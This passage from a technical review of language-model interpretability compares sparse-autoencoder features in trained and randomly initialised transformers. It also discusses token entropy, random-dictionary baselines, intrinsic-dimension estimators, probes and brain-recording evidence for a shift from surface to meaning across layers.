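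Random networks most likely score well because a feature for a single token is very easy to explain. At layer 28 of the step-0 network, one feature fires on the token "old" in "44-year-old" and "age-old", but also in "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". Its explanation, which describes the token as indicating age, scored 0.97. A feature at layer 24 of a re-randomised network fires only on "vegetables". Its explanation, which mentions food, health and nutrition, scored 0.96.

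A study that counts semantic features from their labels could easily count both of these if its judge sees only the explanations, although neither network had learned anything about age or food. The meaning comes from the word itself and from the language model that wrote the explanation.

Commenters made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse on inspection. Another pointed out that Anthropic had tried SAEs on a random one-layer model in 2023. That experiment produced many single-token features, and others that fired in recognisable contexts but had no explanation that made much sense. A third commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

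Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version at the machine-learning conference ICLR has a title about the metrics instead, which fits the evidence better.

### Token entropy in trained and random networks

With base-2 logarithms, token entropy comes out in bits. A feature with 95% of its activation on one token and 5% on another has an entropy of

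$$-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.07+0.22=0.29\ \text{bits}.$$

A feature that spreads its activation evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of $\log_2 16=4$ bits. Heap and colleagues calculated the shares from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, so the measure barely reflects its weaker responses.

Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random networks, and their features did not become more complex in later layers. The noise-input condition had high entropy throughout.

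Individual features from Pythia-6.9B illustrate the pattern. Heap and colleagues published two randomly sampled features for each layer and condition. The table gives the average entropy of each pair. All the published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are apparently normalised rather than in bits.

| Layer | Trained | Re-randomised, learned embeddings | Re-randomised, random embeddings | Step 0 | Noise input |
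|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 28 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

In the trained model, the average rises from 0.14 in the first four sampled layers to 0.52 in the last four, while pooled across the three random networks it falls from 0.12 to 0.08.

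For this measure and these models, the SAE method alone does not produce the shift. The result also weakens the best argument for the strong artefact reading, that attention could blur token clusters even with random weights and so lead SAEs to learn features that cover several tokens. The random networks had attention at every layer, but their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

This reply is incomplete because random attention weights may mix information between positions less strongly than learned ones do. A trained network might therefore blur token clusters more than a random one without computing anything about meaning. A closer null model would match the trained network's activation statistics at each layer as well as the scale of its weights.

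### Entropy is not meaning

High entropy cannot count as evidence of meaning. In the noise-input condition, features have high entropy because they have no stable pattern and so spread over many tokens.

Combining entropy with the explanation score removes part of this ambiguity. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations, but some features in the trained model covered many tokens and still had accurate explanations. Among the sampled features from layers 16 to 28 of the trained model, entropy ranged from 0.41 to 0.74 and explanation scores from 0.63 to 0.96. The noise-input features had similar entropies, between 0.45 and 0.65, but none had an explanation score above 0.57. The late features of the trained model therefore follow patterns that a language model can at least partly describe.

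Some of those patterns look semantic. A feature at layer 16 responds to words about death and funerals, with an entropy of 0.54 and a score of 0.87. Others are less clear. All five sample passages for one feature at layer 28 mention the company Procter & Gamble, and its entropy is 0.42. It may just respond to a fixed name of several tokens, which would make it a surface feature. The sampled feature with the highest entropy, 0.74, has a vague explanation about parts of words.

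Spelling variants can also raise entropy. If "Manhattan", "manhattan" and "MANHATTAN" were each one token, a feature that responded equally to all three would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, even though a spelling rule would fully explain it. Entropy can also be low for a feature that depends on the meaning of the sentence. For example, a feature that fires on "bank" only when the text is about money has an entropy of zero.

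The rise in entropy does not show a boundary either. Two features per layer are far too few to establish the apparent jump after layer 8 in the trained model's sampled values. Even the full averages for Pythia-6.9B are measured four layers apart, so a narrow transition and a gradual rise could look much the same.

The random networks also do not rule out the weak artefact reading. A dictionary could exaggerate a real change in the trained model without creating one in a random network, which has no change to exaggerate. The evidence comes from one model family with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so larger and newer models might behave differently.

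### How sparse structure survives random layers

An SAE can find interpretable features even in a random network. Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for this. Random layers could preserve sparse structure already in the text, or they could create or amplify sparse structure.

The case for preservation starts with simple algebra. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of feature directions plus noise,

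$$x=Dz+\varepsilon,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

The feature activations $z$ have not changed. Each feature has a new direction, but the output is still a sparse sum, so an SAE may recover the same features.

Real layers are also nonlinear, which this argument leaves out. In a small demonstration, Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a random two-layer network with ReLU. The features still formed distinct arms in a plot of the output. Fewer points lay between the arms than before the network, which may be a sign of amplification.

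A further test used 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs recovered the features from the inputs almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. The true directions were unknown for the outputs of a random network, so the measure there was how sparse an SAE could be at a given reconstruction quality.

Before the random network, structured data allowed much sparser reconstructions than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. After it, the difference was small, because even the noise had become fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely. This suggests that a random layer can make unstructured input look somewhat sparse. With GloVe vectors, an older type of learned word embedding, the initial difference from Gaussian noise was smaller. Passing either the GloVe vectors or the noise through a random network again made sparse reconstruction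 easier.

These experiments make both mechanisms plausible, but Heap and colleagues do not determine which one matters more in random transformers. The toy networks also have no attention or residual stream. In a full transformer, the residual stream gives token information another route to the last layer.

Preservation would explain why random networks keep single-token features at every depth. Language suits this mechanism because a rare concept often comes with a rare word, so sparse structure in the tokens already corresponds to meaning. In chess, useful concepts such as a knight fork need not be rare or be tied to any one symbol. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. High scores on random language models may therefore depend on properties of text.

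### Random dictionaries on a trained network

To test random dictionaries on a trained language model, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random writing directions that never change, but it learns which inputs activate each feature.
- The frozen encoder has random reading directions. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move each writing direction, but only while its cosine with the random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

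They compared these with fully trained SAEs at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Two of their tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of evaluations for SAEs. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with and without a property, such as being in French, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the property from that feature. Causal editing swaps feature values between entities. For example, a successful edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language spoken there as French.

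For BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three seeds were:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Feature explanations were about as accurate for the soft-frozen decoder (0.88) as for the fully trained dictionary (0.90). These results support the conclusion that common evaluation scores are insufficient, but the baselines are less random than they may appear. The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal about the model's activations, because a writing direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the starting one ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$). By chance,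 the best match among this dictionary's 73,728 features would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

Both decoder baselines also learn their encoder directions freely. These directions determine what activates a feature, and explanation scores depend on those activations. The frozen-encoder baseline is therefore the stricter test of whether random features can look meaningful. Only about 30% of its features had an explanation score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90.

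The other two tests can barely distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing on the raw coordinates of layer 12, without any SAE, reaches 0.65, so even the fully trained dictionary improves on this by only 0.07. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their similar scores there are weak evidence about their quality.

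Fully trained dictionaries also gave better reconstructions, explaining significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues tested. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing.

### What random dictionaries imply for layer counts

If a nearly random dictionary can produce convincing features, the number of semantic features at one layer is weak evidence of which units the model uses. Subtracting the count for a frozen dictionary from the count for a trained one could remove the change that a study wants to measure, because the frozen dictionary still receives the activations of a trained model. If its features became more semantic with depth, learned directions could not be the cause, so the change would probably come from the activations.

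In the sparse-probing results, the average score of fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries rose from 0.721 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to 0.806 at layer 19. With a frozen random encoder, it rose almost as much, from 0.638 to 0.722. For JumpReLU dictionaries, the rise was 0.109 with full training and 0.066 with a frozen encoder. In this small test, information about the tested properties seems to become easier to read from single directions at the later layer, even when those directions are random.

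This is weak evidence against the strong artefact reading. Two layers are too few to show the shape of a trend, and the differences between seeds are large compared with the rise. The tested properties include language, profession, product type and news topic, and a classifier can partly detect each of these from individual words.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial data. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

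When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features and the other three types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common ones.

This bias could distort a layer profile. Suppose a model represents a rare meaning equally well at layers 8 and 16, but at layer 16 it also combines several rare meanings into a more common one. An SAE might recover only the common feature, and meaning would seem to appear suddenly at layer 16. This example is hypothetical, and the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in language. But it shows how the weak artefact reading could be true even though random networks show no shift.

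### Sparser connections in trained networks

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a measure that separates trained from random networks more clearly than explanation scores do. The method trains one SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output, then calculates how much each output feature changes when an input feature changes slightly:

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial z_i^{\mathrm{out}}}{\partial z_j^{\mathrm{in}}}.$$

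With 32 active features on each side, up to $32^2=1{,}024$ of these values can be nonzero for a given token. If most are close to zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features.

These connections were sparser in trained Pythia models than in models with re-randomised weights. The difference was modest for ordinary SAEs. It grew when training also penalised large values of $J_{ij}$, because this penalty made the connections much sparser in the trained network but had less effect in the random one. Explanation scores for the features barely changed. The measure counts values above fixed thresholds, so a difference in activation scale between the networks could explain some of the gap.

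Sparse connections are more relevant to the stage reading than explanation scores are, because they describe what a block does with its input. The main comparison used layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and a further one used layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Measuring the same gap at every layer of one model would show where learned computation differs most from random processing, but the connected features would still need a separate test for meaning.

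## Intrinsic dimension and probes, without a dictionary

If language models themselves move from surface to meaning with depth, the change should also appear in measurements that use no SAE. Intrinsic dimension describes the shape of a layer's activations, and probes test what a classifier can read from them. In most models tested so far, intrinsic dimension peaks in roughly the layers where probes for syntax and meaning approach their best results. This is good evidence against the strong artefact reading but much weaker evidence for a stage, because the boundaries of the peak are set by convention and the dimension estimates depend on more than linguistic content.

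### Estimating dimension from neighbours

An activation vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, but the vectors that real text produces vary in far fewer independent ways. Researchers estimate how many by running thousands of texts through a model, taking one vector per text at a given layer and measuring the distances between these vectors. Cho and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the local dimension of a dictionary, but applied it to the SAE's directions instead of activations.

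The simplest common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ from each point $i$ to its two nearest neighbours. It assumes that points spread evenly within the ball that reaches the second neighbour. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius, so the first neighbour lies within a distance $r_{i,2}/x$ with probability $x^{-d}$. The ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ therefore exceeds $x$ with the same probability. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, write its density as $p(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1}$. Under this distribution $\ln\mu$ averages $1/d$, which gives the estimate

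$$\hat d = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\right)^{-1}.$$

If the average log-ratio is 0.05, the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, and the estimated dimension is $1/0.05 = 20$. An average of 0.10 gives a dimension of 10. The two distances are more similar in high dimensions because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

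TwoNN looks only at the immediate surroundings of each point, where noise can inflate the estimate. The generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE) instead compares the $k$-th neighbour with the $2k$-th. The ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour fills a share $u = (r_{i,k}/r_{i,2k})^d$ of the volume of the ball that reaches the $2k$-th. If the points spread evenly within the larger ball, this share has the density

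$$g(u) = \frac{\left[u(1-u)\right]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}, \qquad 0 < u < 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, here a normalising constant. With $k=1$ every share is equally likely, which gives the TwoNN distribution again. A computer then searches for the $d$ that makes the observed distances most likely.

The number $k$ is called the scale, and the estimate can depend on it. A cable has three dimensions up close but looks like a line from far away. Noise distorts the estimate at small scales, and curvature and uneven density distort it at large ones. Researchers usually compute the estimate for $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, and choose a range where it hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues made this choice by eye, with one scale for all layers of a given model and corpus. For ordinary text their scales lay between 16 and 128, and halving or doubling them barely changed the curves.

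Dimension alone does not show whether two layers arrange the same texts in the same way. For that, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour $j$ in layer $A$ and looked up the rank $r^B_{ij}$ of that neighbour by distance in layer $B$:

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives $\Delta = 0.1$. If layer $A$ carried no information about neighbours in $B$, the average rank would be about 5,000 and $\Delta$ would be 1. The measure is asymmetric, since $A$ can predict the neighbourhoods of $B$ better than $B$ predicts those of $A$.

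### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues tested OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora (Bookcorpus, the Pile and WikiText-103) and divided the sequences into groups of 10,000. They represented each sequence by the vector at its last token, the only position that attends to the whole sequence. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

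The estimated dimension was on the order of ten in every model. In four of the five models, the first peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the output, which was usually smaller but in OLMo was as high as the first.

The main peak depends on both training and coherent text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, the dimension stayed low in every layer. In Pythia's published training checkpoints, the untrained network had no peak and one grew during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. But shuffling destroys grammar, coherence and predictability together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them the peak depends on.

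Information imbalance also changed around the peak. Texts that were nearest neighbours there were often far apart in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation, but the measure isn't enough to establish this. If new content dominates the distances between vectors, the neighbours will change even if the old content is still in the residual stream.

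The more persuasive evidence is that the peak layers of models from different developers predicted each other's neighbourhoods well. The match was uneven where the peaks differed in height. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models better than those models predicted them. Many language models seem to learn a similar arrangement of texts in these layers.

### What the probes can read

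To find out what the peak layers contain, Cheng and colleagues trained a small neural network with 200 hidden units on each layer, separately for each of five tasks:

| Task | Type | What the probe has to decide | Accuracy with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Surface | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | Drops sharply from the start of the peak or shortly before |
| Word Content | Surface | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Drops after the first few layers, then tends to rise after the peak |
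| Bigram Shift | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring tokens are in the wrong order | Near its best within the peak, then mostly level |
| Coordination Inversion | Semantic | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | Near its best within the peak, then mostly level |
| Odd Man Out | Semantic | Whether a random word stands in place of a noun or verb | Near its best within the peak, then mostly level |

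Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the real probes were not simply memorising their examples. OPT provides the best evidence that the probe results are linked to the peak in intrinsic dimension. Its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models. Information about sentence length is also lost later, and performance on the syntactic and semantic tasks levels off later. These changes would not have moved with the peak if they were tied to layer number.

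The tasks do not quite test the shift to meaning, however. In all three syntactic and semantic tasks, the probe has to detect whether something is wrong with a sentence, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility". It could do so from how unlikely the odd word is in context, even if the model had no representation that stays the same when the wording changes. Language models learn to estimate how likely words are, so success could partly reflect that skill.

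The choice of tasks also matters. Cheng and colleagues left out three tasks on tense and grammatical number because probes solved them almost perfectly at every layer, possibly by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, and two on sentence structure because the results were hard to interpret. The remaining tasks were those on which accuracy could still rise. If the tense and number probes detected real grammatical information, some of it was available long before the peak.

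The late recovery of word content has at least two possible explanations. The model may be making input words easier to read again, or it may be encoding the words it is about to predict. Cheng and colleagues favour the second explanation. Texts often repeat words, so encoding predicted words could also improve a probe's accuracy on input words. Under either explanation, the recovery fits the return of surface features that some SAE studies found in late layers, and a dictionary could not have caused it because none was used here.

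Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers on each layer to identify the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. Accuracy levelled off within the intrinsic-dimension peak and stayed high in later layers. Sentiment and toxicity can often be predicted from a bag of words, so these results are stronger evidence of how usable a layer's information is than of abstraction.

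They also compared the peak with each model's surprisal, the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token. An earlier peak onset went with lower surprisal, meaning better prediction (rank correlation 0.65, $p = 0.01$). A higher peak did too, but less clearly (−0.46, $p = 0.09$). Both correlations use 15 combinations of model and corpus. Since the onset hardly varied between corpora, there are closer to five independent points than 15, and the $p$-value for onset is probably too low.

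### From a peak to a stage

Cheng and colleagues place the end of the peak at the first inflection point after its maximum, where the curve's descent starts to slow, and the beginning where the rising curve reaches the same height. Any single hump counts as a phase under this rule. If the dimension followed a smooth bell curve centred on layer 13 with a standard deviation of five layers, layers 8 to 18 would be marked as a phase, although nothing changes abruptly at either edge.

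A wide peak also makes agreement with the probes less surprising. The peak from layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 covers over 40% of a 32-layer network, so a probe whose accuracy levelled off at a random depth would often do so inside it. OPT's peak is a stricter test because it covers only about a fifth of the layers. Even for OPT, the comparison only uses the point where accuracy levels off. A stage would require most of the rise in accuracy to happen inside the peak, but accuracy could climb steadily from the first layer and still level off there.

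*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), a later study, weakens the surface side of the case. It used similar probes on six OPT and Pythia models of different sizes. Semantic information was again easiest to read near the peak, but surface information declined over the layers independently of the peak. Meaning may therefore become easier to read in the middle of a network for reasons unrelated to the loss of surface information.

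The same study shows how far the location can move. It gives the layer with the highest dimension at the chosen scale, at half that scale and at double:

| Model | Layers | Half the scale | Chosen scale | Double the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
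| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

OPT-125M and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers, but intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 9 in one and layer 3 in the other. The choice of scale matters less, though it moves the peak in Pythia-410M by up to five layers because that model's curve is nearly flat. If the peak marks a stage, the stage's depth depends on the model family, and in some models its centre can't be located to within a few layers.

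The peak and the probes, like the SAE evidence, do not show which layer computed the information or whether later layers use it. Cheng and colleagues (2025) did not remove or alter any layers, so their claim of a phase transition is based on correlation.

### What the estimators respond to

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) make the most fundamental criticism in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They point out that neural network layers are generally Lipschitz maps, which can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor. Such a map can bend a line into a curve but cannot turn it into a surface, so it cannot raise the true dimension of its input. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not follow the true dimension, even after allowing for a consistent bias.

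They add a simpler argument for language models. A model's vocabulary is finite, so texts of limited length can produce only finitely many vectors at any layer, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

The theorem about Lipschitz maps applies to everything a layer receives, which in a transformer means the vectors at all positions. The set of last-token vectors can still gain dimensions from one layer to the next, because attention copies information from earlier positions into the last one. The argument from finite vocabularies does cover last-token vectors, but it gives every layer a dimension of zero, so it cannot be used to favour one profile over another. Both arguments rule out reading the estimates as true dimensions, though the estimates may still usefully describe the cloud of vectors at a chosen scale.

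Schulte and Rügamer also examined what drives the profile in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1 and raises the TwoNN estimate. For example, if typical distances of 1.0 and 1.1 became 2.0 and 2.1, the estimate would rise from about 10 to about 20. The profile closely resembled that of an entropy measure, which is high when variance spreads over many linear directions and low when a few directions dominate.

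On this account, the peak is a real change in how the activations' variance is spread across directions. A layer could raise the estimated dimension by amplifying differences that were already present, without computing anything new about meaning. The spread could also affect SAEs, since activations that vary in more directions should be harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of features.

The choice of last tokens can also distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) first compared texts ending in nouns with texts ending in prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun set contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition set only about 43. When both sets had 25 words with 400 texts each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

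To explain the reversal, they built sets of 10,000 texts in which the number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. Vectors for the same final word tend to form a cluster. If a set has $n$ different final words, each cluster has $m = 10{,}000/n$ points. When the rank of an estimator's farther neighbour is below $m$, all the neighbours it uses can come from one cluster, and the estimate then measures how context changes a single word. Once that rank reaches $m$, some neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate starts to describe the vocabulary. The results changed at the predicted point for every scale tested.

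Cheng and colleagues placed no restriction on the final word, so their samples must mix these cases. If "the" ended 5% of 10,000 sequences, it would account for 500 points, enough to fill a neighbourhood of 64. A rarer word would account for only a few. Some of the change with depth could therefore come from clusters loosening. But variety in the final word cannot explain the whole peak, because shuffling removes the peak without changing word frequencies.

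When Osman and colleagues checked the clusters in Qwen3-8B, they found that almost all of a vector's nearest neighbours in early and middle layers ended in the same noun, provided the set contained enough of them. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets. Last-token vectors are therefore still grouped by the current word well into the middle of the network. The word's identity is partly semantic, since a noun usually keeps its meaning from text to text, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that middle layers have discarded the surface of the input.

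### Meaning in a low-dimensional valley

Valeriani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where meaning is clearest. In transformers trained on proteins and on images, they found that the intrinsic dimension peaked in the first part of the network and then fell, and that meaning was clearest after the fall. Proteins had the same semantic label if they shared an evolutionary origin despite very different sequences. The share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours with the same label grew smoothly through the peak, reached about 0.8 where the dimension levelled off at a low value, and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the largest image model, the share of an image's neighbours showing the same subject was highest at a depth of about 40%, where the dimension had a local minimum.

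Valeriani and colleagues' evidence for language is thin, and they present it as a preliminary test on one dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment. In Llama-2-70B, the intrinsic dimension had three peaks with two minima between them. Neighbouring sentences had the same sentiment label most often at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the network.

Two differences in method could account for much of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors over all positions, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token. They also tested for meaning in different ways, and the nearest-neighbour test is stricter than the probe. A probe can find a property along any direction, however small its share of the variance, but nearest neighbours share a label only if that label has a large effect on overall distance. A model could therefore make many properties readable while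 its representation has a high dimension, then compress the representation until a few of them dominate. Probes would then detect meaning at the peak in dimension, but the nearest-neighbour test would detect it only after the peak.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the conflict harder to dismiss as a difference between proteins and text. It compares reasoning problems that follow the same rule but use two vocabularies with no words in common. In the middle layers, the two versions' representations became more similar and probes identified the rule more accurately, while the intrinsic dimension fell. Similarity across separate vocabularies is closer to the definition of a semantic feature than detecting a misplaced word. But the vectors came from the model's own reasoning steps rather than random passages, so the profile might differ for that reason.

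Even the shape of the dimension profile across layers depends on the measure. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) uses a linear measure, the number of principal components that account for nearly all of a layer's variance. By this measure, GPT and Gemma models are most compressed in early and final layers, which would fit a peak in between. Llama models are most compressed in the intermediate layers, yet Cheng and colleagues' nonlinear estimate puts Llama-3-8B's highest dimension there. So neither a high nor a low dimension is a general sign of meaning.

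### Replications and different kinds of sentence

The peak itself has replicated well. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found an expansion followed by a contraction in six smaller models from three families. The TwoNN estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in all of them, although their vectors ranged from 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the original study to Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B and OLMo-2-13B, alongside Llama, Mistral and Pythia. On 100-word Wikipedia passages, intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models. Probe results were noisy, but accuracy on the syntactic and semantic tasks tended to be highest there. The research team overlaps with that of the original study, and all six models date from 2024 or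 earlier. Osman and colleagues used a 2025 model, Qwen3-8B, but they tested the estimator and not the link between the peak and meaning.

Baroni and colleagues then compared sentences that differ in one respect, and the differences appeared at different depths:

- Nested clauses joined by "that" had a higher dimension than a flat series joined by "and". In most models the gap opened at the peak or just before it, and it lasted to the end.
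- Sentences with a clause between subject and verb had a higher dimension than versions with the clause at the end. This gap was usually confined to the layers before the peak. After it, the curves merged or, in four of the six models, changed places.
- Sentences with an ambiguous relative clause had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones at most depths.

These differences look like several changes at different depths, which the gradual reading allows. If one bounded stage handled all structure and meaning, they should begin in about the same layers. The pattern also depends on the last token. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the second pair may reverse order because only one version ends inside the extra clause.

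They also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. For the nested and flat sentences, removing layers inside the peak changed the prediction especially often in four of the six models. For the other two contrasts, only removing the first or last layers changed it especially often. This is some causal evidence that the peak layers matter for deeply nested sentences, but a changed prediction does not show that the removed layer supplied meaning.

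### Two phases and the brain

Brain recordings are another way to examine a layer without an SAE. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. For every layer of three OPT models and Pythia-6.9B, they fitted a linear map from the layer's activations to the activity of each small region of the brain, then tested how well the map predicted new recordings.

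Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with average correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 across the four models. In OPT-1.3B, brain prediction was best at layer 17 of 24, where the error in predicting the next token from intermediate activations also began to fall sharply. Cheng and Antonello therefore propose an abstraction phase, which builds up a representation of the input, and a prediction phase, which uses that representation to predict the next token. The transition was more gradual in Pythia.

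Any two curves that rise and then fall around the same depth will correlate across layers, whatever causes them, so high correlations are easy to obtain here. Changes during training are better evidence. During Pythia-6.9B's training, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension moved and then settled at layer 13, where prediction of brain activity was also best, and layer position alone would not produce such a match.

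The prediction phase is also less separate than its name makes it sound. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found that next-token prediction improved steadily through all the layers of the language models they tested, including those before the peak. The best layer for predicting brain activity is not always at the peak either. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used image captions to predict activity in the visual cortex, and found that the best layers came after the high-dimensional phase.

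Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also tested whether high dimension by itself explains the link with the brain. They gave each word a random vector and expanded these vectors into random features whose dimension they could raise. Above a dimension of about 150, the correlation with brain activity levelled off near 0.04, while lower-dimensional layers of language and speech models exceeded 0.1. They conclude that high dimension is probably a by-product of learning rich features of language.

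## How the training objective and activation geometry shape a dictionary

Intrinsic dimension, probes and brain recordings all suggest that a language model's activations change with depth, but SAEs could still distort that change. They may reconstruct some layers better than others. Their training treats each token separately, which may favour surface detail over meaning. Training them to keep few features active can also split a broad concept into narrower ones. Each fault could reduce the number of semantic features, but one that is equally strong at every layer cannot create a shift in a model that has none.

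### Uneven reconstruction

A dictionary describes only the part of an activation that the SAE reconstructs. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues found in *The Geometric Wall* (2026) that the size of this part varies with depth. They evaluated 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. For each token, they divided the squared length of the reconstruction error by the squared length of the activation, then averaged the middle 90% of these values so that a few unusual tokens would not dominate. This relative error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle of the network, dips, and then rises sharply at the end.

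Researchers at OpenAI had earlier described how such errors depend on a dictionary's size, using a single layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues applied the same scaling law to other layers:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

Here $L$ is the error, $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $k$ is the average number active on a token. $A$ sets how much error extra features can remove, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly they remove it. $B$ is the error that would remain however many features the dictionary had. $A$, $\alpha$ and $B$ all depend on $k$.

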